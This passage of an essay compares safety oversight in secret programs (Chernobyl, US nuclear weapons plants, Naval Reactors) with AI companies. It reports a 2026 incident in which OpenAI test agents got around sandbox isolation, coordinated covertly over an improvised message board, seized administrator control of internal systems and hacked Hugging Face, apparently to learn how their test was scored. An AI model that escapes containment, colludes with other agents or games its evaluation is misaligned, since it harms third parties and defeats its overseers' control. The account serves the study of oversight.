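Vladimir Volkov headed the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety. On 1 May 1986, five days after the Chernobyl explosion, he wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blaming the control rods and the effect of steam in the core instead of the operators. On 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders with the same argument. Both letters came after the accident, although popular accounts often present Volkov as someone whose warnings went unheeded before it. The documented warnings from before 1986, such as those sent after Ignalina, came from institutions.

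In June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings on the causes. By then experts from the power ministry had also identified the faulty rods, but the meetings put the blame almost entirely on the staff. Aleksandrov's institute had been responsible for the reactor's science, so he had a large stake in the design he was judging. This is close to what Kantrowitz meant by a cherished error.

The Soviet delegation presented the official version to foreign experts in Vienna that August. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that the delegation's account acknowledged the danger from steam. But the delegation left out the rod fault. Western analysts, who had no access to the secret letters, tried to reproduce the explosion from the incomplete Soviet figures. Some found that steam alone did not account for it and proposed that the rods had added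 to the surge. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect abroad in 1987.

### Targets, design and the regulator

Pressure to produce electricity shaped the RBMK reactor from the beginning. A 1966 government plan called for 8 gigawatts from RBMKs by 1977. Planners compared three reactor types for Chernobyl and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds, but the ministries chose it because its equipment was easier to get. The designers of the shutdown system wanted it to reduce power gradually where possible, so that a fault would not suddenly cut supply to the grid. Bonuses and penalties also encouraged staff to put output first.

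Some errors came from weak science. Soviet computers were outdated, and adequate three-dimensional models of the core became available only shortly before the accident. Experience with military reactors had also led specialists to believe that good instructions were enough to guarantee safety. Secrecy probably helped that belief persist, since few civilian engineers could learn what had gone wrong in the weapons complex.

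The regulator should have caught the design's violations of the safety rules. Shteynberg's commission found that Unit 4 violated nine articles of the Soviet nuclear safety regulations, yet the plant's safety report listed no violations and the authorities approved it in 1975. Until 1984 the main nuclear safety regulator was a division of Medium Machine Building, the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Iran's regulator has a similar weakness because it is part of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran.

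The IAEA concluded that independent review would surely have exposed the reactor's defects. But the designers and the Kurchatov Institute already knew about the control rod defect by the end of 1983. Another secret study would have added little unless the reviewers could order the reactors shut down. The ministry announced its main corrections less than a month and a half after the explosion, and many of them were based on proposals that engineers had made years earlier.

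## The United States nuclear weapons program: hazards under secrecy and the review bodies built inside it

The United States built its first nuclear weapons in secret under the army, and civilian agencies took over the plants in 1947. For about forty years those agencies judged the safety of their own work, and they contaminated land and kept accidents secret.

The program also provides the best evidence that secret work can have real safety review. In 1988 Congress created a board of experts with security clearances to examine the weapons plants. The navy's reactor office has combined strict secrecy with strong technical discipline for even longer. But the board has lost most of its members and some of its access since 2025, and secrecy was not the main reason.

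### Feynman at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, from ordinary uranium. The bomb's designers worked at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and the army let almost no information pass between the two sites. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how a bomb worked, and that the workers under them did not know what they were making.

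Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, went to Oak Ridge over the army's objections because the staff there kept measuring the uranium-235 wrongly. He saw men wheeling a tank of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and were shocked when he asked whether it might explode. By Feynman's account, the army first responded by complaining that Segrè's information had upset the staff.

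The danger was criticality, the point at which enough uranium-235 or plutonium is close enough together to sustain a chain reaction. Reaching that point by accident releases a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby, usually without a large explosion.

The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never hold that much at once. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235, so a much smaller amount can go critical in a solution. Feynman put it at less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the amount needed for a bomb. The physics is sound, since less than a kilogram is enough in water, compared with about 50 kilograms for a bare metal sphere.

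J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had two groups calculate safe amounts and sent Feynman to explain the results. Feynman found that Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but missed another stack on the other side of the wall. Workers only had to space the boxes out and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the reasons. Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the reasons. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up small groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers began to redesign the plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build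 up.

Most of this story rests on the memory of Feynman, a famous storyteller, but other accounts support its outline. The National Park Service records that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he helped engineers calculate how to store material safely. *Searching for a response* (2019), a paper on the history of physics, also says that Oppenheimer sent him there. Explore Oak Ridge, citing James Gleick's biography of Feynman, describes drums of 300 to 3,000 gallons in potentially unsafe arrangements. None of these accounts independently confirms the conversation with the colonel, and some may be based on Feynman's own telling.

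Feynman exaggerated when he said the plant would have blown up. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution drained into a drum at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant and went critical. The reaction irradiated eight workers, but all survived the immediate effects and the building stayed standing. When Segrè noticed the danger, it was also still mostly in the future, because the plant had produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021) write in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* that larger amounts of pure material arrived from late 1944 onward.

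Knowing the physics did not by itself prevent accidents. The first four criticality accidents, which Hutchinson and colleagues also discuss, all happened at Los Alamos, where people understood the danger best. The physicists Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin died in two of them, both involving the same plutonium core. The laboratory stopped assembling near-critical material by hand only after Slotin's death in 1946.

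Feynman told a similar story about the young army technicians who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission to tell them. They had solved three problems in the previous nine months, but in the next three months they solved nine and invented better methods. Feynman had also just replaced a manager who had neglected the group, so telling the technicians the purpose of their work may not explain all of the improvement.

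### Four decades of self-regulation

After the war the Atomic Energy Commission owned the weapons plants, and companies such as DuPont ran them under contract. The Department of Energy inherited them in 1977. Federal law required civilian nuclear power plants to obtain licences, but the weapons plants were overseen only by the agency that needed their output. In *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), Greg Sosson, a senior department official, still describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of these facilities.

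According to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, nuclear weapons plants had little outside health and environmental oversight until news reports of contamination and safety violations led Congress to investigate in the 1980s. In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington state deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine in an experiment meant to help detect Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind learned of it in 1986, when public pressure led the Department of Energy to release about 19,000 pages of records.

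After Chernobyl, the department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to examine its production reactors. The council's committee reported in 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, partly because its own staff had less technical expertise. The committee recommended independent outside oversight.

In 1988 congressional investigators made public a 1985 DuPont memorandum that listed thirty serious incidents over about three decades at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina. Officials in Washington said they had not known about the incidents, while DuPont said it had told the government's local office. As with the Soviet reactor accident at Leningrad, the information did not get from one part of a secret organisation to another. Classification cannot explain this failure, because many people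 at headquarters had clearances.

By the end of 1988, none of the reactors that made plutonium and tritium for American weapons was running, largely because of age and safety problems. Decades of putting output first had contributed to the shutdowns.

### A safety board with clearances

In September 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which does not report to the Department of Energy. Sosson attributes the law to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. The Board is meant to have five expert members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and a technical staff with security clearances.

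The law requires the energy secretary to give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the Board considers necessary. The secretary can deny access to a person who lacks a clearance or does not need the access for their duties. The Board reviews the plants where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, and it can see weapons information when it needs to, but it does not oversee weapon design.

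The Board can't order a plant to do anything. Its strongest tool is a formal recommendation, which the secretary may reject but must answer publicly. The department rejected the Board's 2019 recommendation on the tritium facilities at Savannah River. The Board then required the department to report yearly on its own safety improvements there.

Publicity gives the Board some influence where it lacks authority. Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* reports that the Board's staff told a meeting of earthquake scientists in 2026 about geological faults running through an underground laboratory in Nevada. Researchers there place plutonium or similar material next to high explosives. People had known about the faults since at least 1989, but nobody had worked out whether they could move in an earthquake. The department said in December 2024 that it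 planned to investigate, and the Board said the department had taken no substantive action since then.

The Board also gives workers a way to dissent without revealing secrets. According to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board guidance, department staff and contractors can bring safety concerns to the Board. Allegations from workers led it to investigate quality checks on safety components for nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas. In October 2025, the Board sent the department nineteen suggested improvements.

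### The 2018 order and Congress's answer

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which Defense Daily reported would sharply limit the Board's access to the department's contractors. The order also let the department decide what the Board needed and withhold drafts and internal deliberations.

Congress responded by amending the law through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. The amendments narrowed the secretary's grounds for refusing access and confirmed that the Board could see internal deliberations, provided it did not publish them. Congress's auditors later found that the order had wrongly let the department decide on access. The department replaced the order, and in February 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum on how they would work together.

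The system corrected itself only because Congress, which had its own auditors and the power to rewrite the law, sided with the reviewers.

### The Board since 2025

The Board lost its quorum of three early in 2025, when Joyce Connery retired. Thomas Summers left on 18 October at the end of his second term, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Congress had contributed to the problem by barring members from staying past their terms in most cases. The same 2020 act had strengthened the Board's access, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025).

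The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum the Board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations and could give only nonbinding advice. The secretary had never been required to follow the formal recommendations but did have to answer them in public. Lee was still the only member in July 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*.

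Access worsened over the same period. The Board listed no denials in its July 2025 report to Congress and complained only of delays in its January 2026 report. On 10 March 2026, Sosson and another senior official, James McConnell, told field offices to withhold drafts and deliberations. They also told staff to send headquarters any request that might exceed the Board's authority instead of answering it.

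Their memorandum argues that the department is itself responsible for safety, that the president and secretary have a right to confidential advice, and that the Board's staff had sometimes sought more access than the law allows. They were right that the Board has no power to direct operations. Their position on drafts is much weaker, because Congress settled that question in 2020 and the department accepts the result in its own current order. As the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) pointed out in a letter of 29 April, they also cited the law's exclusion of weapon safety from the Board's functions but left out the next sentence, which entitles the Board to weapons information.

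In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months and that the Board's access problems were the worst in its history. The Board had been unable to review electrical testers that could send stray current into a nuclear explosive at Pantex. The department had also refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at the same plant, saying the reviews were internal.

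In the eight cases, officials called meetings internal, described documents as drafts or said that a subject was outside the Board's remit. They never claimed that the reviewers lacked a clearance. Some career officials separately argued that the department need not answer a Board without a quorum. Haste is a more likely cause than secrecy, since the department was trying to increase weapons production and loosen its rules at the same time. In August 2026 it revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four. In a letter that November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's inspector general to find out whether cost-cutting had driven the changes.

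The access dispute was still unresolved in late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported from Nevada in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. But the Board kept publishing. Its one-page account of a fire at a Savannah River laboratory on 28 October appears in La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*. Workers had been processing far larger quantities of radioactive material than before when some of it caught fire. The extinguisher failed, and the fire burned for 45 minutes. Security measures slowed the emergency response because some first responders' badges lacked the designation they needed to enter. Tests found no contamination of workers.

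### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the navy and the Energy Department, is responsible for the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the program in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. An executive order that year gave his successors eight-year terms, which Congress later wrote into law. These terms are far longer than most military postings, so a director usually stays long enough to face the consequences of his decisions.

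Ship captains take their missions from fleet commanders but report reactor problems directly to the director. The office keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, who answer to headquarters rather than to local managers. Someone who finds a fault can therefore report it without going through the person whose schedule it would disrupt.

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 cited Naval Reactors as a model for NASA. It praised the program for insisting on hearing minority opinions and bad news. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to examine it critically themselves. Congress's auditors, who had spent years criticising the rest of the Department of Energy, found no significant deficiencies at the program's facilities in 1991.

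The program reports thousands of reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Secrecy alone evidently did not cause the fatal reactor accidents on Soviet submarines, since American submarines were secret too.

That record depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a leak or an electrical failure shut down its reactor. The restart procedure was slow, which may have deprived the crew of the power they needed to surface. Naval Reactors later shortened the procedure. The discipline has also lapsed at times. In 2007 the navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's water and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled dozens of sailors from the program for cheating on exams at a training school.

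Outsiders can verify only part of the record, because much of it is classified and the 1988 law exempts Naval Reactors from the Board's oversight. Civilian nuclear regulators have reviewed its reactor designs, but only as advisers. The program also has advantages that few others share, including generous funding and decades of experience with similar reactors. It is hard to tell how much of its success a new project could repeat if its technology changed every few months.

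### Conditions for review inside a secret program

In each case the reviewers had clearance, technical knowledge and a backer the plant's managers could not ignore. Feynman was about 26 and had no authority at Oak Ridge, but the army needed Los Alamos to vouch for the plant. The Board could rely on Congress in 2018. Naval Reactors has its own authority over the reactors, so its engineers do not have to persuade a production manager that a fault matters.

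Of the two permanent bodies, the Board is independent of the plants but can't stop work. Naval Reactors can, but it mostly reviews itself. The Board's experience suggests that a legal right of access is not enough if the president leaves seats empty and the operator stops answering letters.

None of these arrangements was made under attack. A Japanese balloon bomb briefly cut power to Hanford in March 1945, but it had drifted across the Pacific with no particular target. The colonel at Oak Ridge had good reason to fear spies, since Klaus Fuchs was passing the bomb's secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. But the colonel did not know about Fuchs, and enemy bombers had not just found his plant. Congress created the Board when the Cold War was easing and most of the production reactors had already stopped. Leaders rebuilding after a raid would have to admit independent reviewers while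 they were hunting for a traitor and wanted the weapon most urgently.

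## Safety review in AI companies: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

AI companies guard their trade secrets but are much more open than a weapons plant. Staff can resign and talk to reporters, outside organisations test the models, and the companies publish safety reports that anyone can criticise. These checks faced a hard test in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves over long periods) at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

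Openness made the failure hard to hide. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and two weeks later outside researchers were reading OpenAI's internal records. Openness did not prevent the break-in, however, since OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks and let the tests continue. A classified project might have kept its agents off the internet more reliably, but it could also have concealed its role in a break-in.

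The incident is a useful baseline because it shows which checks worked while OpenAI was still fairly open. Nobody had attacked the company, so the incident is not evidence of how an AI company would react to sabotage.

### The checks on an AI company

OpenAI says that two bodies review its safety work. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of safety leaders from across the company, assesses the models' capabilities and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices. The advisory group is probably not an independent safety staff, because the managers it advises are also responsible for output.

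Companies also publish safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. OpenAI's rival Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which outsiders can dispute. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report that covers catastrophic risk from models that automate research. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version after the review.

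OpenAI has let external evaluators test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they looked at dangers such as deception and hacking. But Apollo Research objects in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face incident began much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

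Staff who stop trusting these arrangements can resign and say why. An Anthropic researcher did so after the Hugging Face incident, and the resignation drew lawmakers' attention, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately.

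In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages on an internal system, and by 26 May some had used that system to reach the internet. An internal team noticed signs of both around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

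Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the internal system. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and told the software's maker about the weakness on 6 July. The hacking tests resumed the next day.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point that the message board existed or why the messages mattered. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June. The information had stopped partway up the company, much as DuPont's reports of accidents at Savannah River never reached Washington, but OpenAI does not suggest that secrecy rules were the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded more bluntly that OpenAI had missed some of the signs and failed to act on them.

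Haste may have played a part, since the tests resumed so soon after the rebuild, but OpenAI has not explained that decision. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that a culture of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety was to blame, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The same failure could have happened in a classified project. Compartmentation might have made it more likely, because the team that noticed the messages in May might not have been allowed to tell the responders about them in June. But the agents would have been much less likely to reach an outside company from a network with no physical link to the internet, even if they had taken over systems inside that network.

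### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and copied private code and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, partly with its own AI tools, and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose system it was. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

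OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's internal systems started a separate investigation. The following day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI system. On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

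OpenAI stopped the hacking tests at once. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the main model's whole family, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of that model and others derived from it. It still found one more version to shut down on 29 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused training again in September after another agent got past network restrictions. OpenAI decided on these pauses itself, under heavy public attention. The managers of a classified project could have ordered the same pauses, but they would not have faced public pressure to do so.

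### Would the victim have noticed anyway?

Supporters of a secret government project could correctly reply that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and would also have noticed it if the agents had belonged to an intelligence agency. Hugging Face could still have warned the public, and might eventually have used the address to work out where the attack came from.

But it would have needed the project's cooperation to be sure. OpenAI's responders could contact Hugging Face and compare findings. Their counterparts in a classified project would have needed permission to tell a company without clearances which systems they ran and what they were testing. Officials could have refused permission and let the police keep looking for a criminal. The Soviet authorities made a similar choice in 1957 when they evacuated villagers near Mayak without telling them why.

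The supporters could add that a government project would have its own defenders, perhaps with better knowledge of hacking than any company has, but OpenAI's defenders were already looking at the right evidence on 27 June. They lacked a rule requiring them to stop. OpenAI has since adopted one for the most serious alerts from the software that monitors its models' reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A classified project could adopt the same rule, and secrecy would not make it less effective.

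Another weakness of relying on victims is that some of them notice nothing. OpenAI was late in telling Australia about its agents' activity on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach. A victim that has noticed nothing depends on the developer to search its own records and report what it finds. OpenAI has been doing this since the summer, but the delay shows that an open company can also leave outsiders uninformed.

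### What the outside investigators could examine

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke with nine of its researchers, and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave the public a far clearer picture of the scale. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's data, but METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. This matters for prevention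 because locking away the answers would not stop agents from trying to trick the scoring.

The investigators took no payment, although they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, and it increased the number of agent records it shared from about 285 to about 1,300. The team could not read all of this in the time available and had to rely on AI agents, including one of the models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. METR warned that these agents often made mistakes and that it could not rule out deliberate deception.

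OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven agreed questions, with a focus on 7–13 July. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation, so OpenAI's account is the only public explanation of why staff let the tests continue after 27 June. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR wrote that, except where noted, it had lost nothing important to its conclusions this way. It also admitted that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators had influenced some of its editorial decisions.

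METR had asked for something broader. According to The Decoder, it proposed independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies would work.

A government could let cleared experts investigate a classified project even more deeply, without company lawyers limiting their questions. The IAEA's weapon designers did something comparable with Iraq's captured documents in 1992. But METR's team started work nine days after OpenAI identified its agents. If the project had been classified, investigators who first needed clearances would have found it hard to start that quickly, and the public might never have learned the result.

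### The employees' letter and the October firings

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to pace the development of AI. More than 1,100 employees signed it. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, later put the total at 1,386. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of the staff of the leading AI laboratories, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

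The letter's request involved no technical secrets, so staff with clearances could in principle sign something similar, but it would be much harder to organise. The letter's signatories came from competing companies and made their demand publicly, whereas compartmentation discourages cleared staff from comparing worries even with colleagues in the same building. Security officers could also treat a cleared employee's signature as a reason to review their access, and Sakharov lost his access after his essay appeared abroad.

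People who dissent at a private company can lose their jobs too. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denied having leaked intellectual property. All three had recently voiced alarm in public, though Korbak had also written that he was glad OpenAI allowed him to criticise it.

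OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in their letter of protest. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

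The effect on other staff may not depend on who is right. An outside investigator needs to know much of what a company most wants to protect, and employees who deal with the investigator must judge each time how much to say. If a mistake can end their careers, they are safest saying little. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three feared this effect, and Mowshowitz noticed that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the affair. Their silence is weak evidence of fear, since employees seldom discuss a colleague's dismissal in public.

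The firings are the part of the OpenAI case that most resembles the weapons programs, where security rules gave managers a way to remove people who caused trouble. But the three researchers could tell their side publicly at once. They published their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October, and OpenAI replied publicly the next day. In a classified project, they would have risked prosecution if the letter had touched on secret material, despite any protection under whistleblower law. They might also have lost the clearance they needed for similar work elsewhere because of the accusation alone.

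### The promise of embedded evaluators

The dismissed researchers also worried that OpenAI would abandon its promise to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to that of its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the promise on 12 September, after Anthropic had made the same commitment.

Anthropic began on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions. This is a practical answer to Bostrom's worry about reports that help attackers.

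Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have weaker rights, and SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

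OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

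The terms fall short of what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without OpenAI's approval. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat. Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

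On 27 June the responders knew about the agents' message board, but their leaders did not. An evaluator who could read staff discussions, or whom a worried engineer could approach in private, might have warned them.

As of December 2026, Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to keeping its pledge. Both companies still choose their own evaluators, and the terms they have described don't let evaluators stop a training run. The evaluators' main power is to publish, as it is for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. That power would be hard to preserve in a classified AI project. The Board can often describe a fault in a building or a procedure without revealing how a weapon works, but evidence that a model is dangerous may consist of the abilities the government wants to hide.

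## Plans and first steps to bring AI projects under security agencies, 2024–2026

Since 2024 some strategists have urged the US government to guard AI companies as it guards weapons laboratories, although no foreign power is publicly known to have bombed or sabotaged an AI company. In 2026 officials took some first steps. The Pentagon blacklisted a company that limited military use of its models, intelligence agencies got an early look at new models, and President Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of AI policy.

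None of this gives a security agency authority over an AI company's staff or its safety decisions. But leaders who wanted that authority after an attack would already have written plans and officials in place. Himmler, too, had been trying to take over the German rocket program for months before the bombing of Peenemünde gave him a chance to do so.

### Aschenbrenner's call to lock down the laboratories

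Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought American companies might, within three or four years, build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and that China could steal it. A finished model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file gets the model without paying to develop it. At the time, he worried even more about the theft of research methods, which a spy could memorize. He thought stealing them could be worth as much to China as a tenfold increase in computing power.

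He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and as physically secure as the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". The government would vet them intensively, test their integrity and threaten leakers with prison. The details of each breakthrough would stay within a small group, since he guessed that only dozens of people at a laboratory needed to know them.

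Aschenbrenner argued that only the state could provide this level of protection. He relied mainly on one unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights from a private company even after the company made a crash effort to improve its defences.

Safety was among his reasons. He argued that the United States would have time to make AI safe if it led China by a year or two, but none if it led by only a month or two. He also wanted developers to test dangerous systems on isolated computers, and the break-in at Hugging Face two years later showed why. He wanted several people to have to approve any code before it ran, which could restrain a reckless manager.

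None of the measures listed in Situational Awareness protects an employee who objects or lets an outsider examine whether the AI itself is safe. Aschenbrenner assumed that a country with a comfortable lead would use it to improve safety. The United States had a four-year lead in nuclear weapons after 1945, yet the agencies that ran its plants still put production ahead of safety.

Kantrowitz had cited Niels Bohr against secrecy, but Aschenbrenner used Bohr as a warning. He retold how Bohr in 1939 opposed Leo Szilard and other physicists who wanted to hide their work on nuclear fission from the Nazis. Aschenbrenner thought the scientists accepted secrecy just in time. The story is a good argument for keeping a discovery from an enemy, but it has little to do with how a secret project finds its own mistakes.

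He predicted that the government would eventually demand a crackdown on security, and that adopting extreme measures all at once would damage research far more than adopting them gradually. An attack could force that kind of rush.

### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The recommendation covered contracts, funding and priority for supplies, but not staff vetting, secrecy or safety review.

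*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined in much more detail how such a project might work. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, special forces operators and AI researchers. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Some of their evidence is public, such as a former Google engineer's theft of AI trade secrets and a Chinese hacking group's attempts to trick OpenAI employees. Their more alarming claim, that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, rests on unnamed insiders, and they redacted parts of the text, so outsiders cannot check how bad the problem was.

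The Harrises treated laboratory staff as a large part of the danger. Many leading researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and the Harrises warned that Beijing also recruits people, including US citizens, through family or financial ties. Strict vetting on those grounds might catch spies, but it could also remove many of the people who understand the models well enough to notice a fault.

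The Harrises gave oversight more attention than Aschenbrenner had. They wanted a system like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) unchecked. The project would also have to judge how well it could control its AI before deciding what to build next, although they wanted to balance this against speed. But a chain of command governs who may use a finished weapon, and does little for an engineer who has found a defect in one still being built.

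Harris and Harris also give reason to doubt that private companies protect dissent any better. Researchers told them that executives at some laboratories had rejected staff requests for tighter security. One former researcher said laboratories were cracking down on employees they suspected of talking to the government. Aschenbrenner had criticised OpenAI's security in an internal memo before the company fired him, allegedly for leaking. A government project might at least let such employees take their concerns to officials.

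### One project or several

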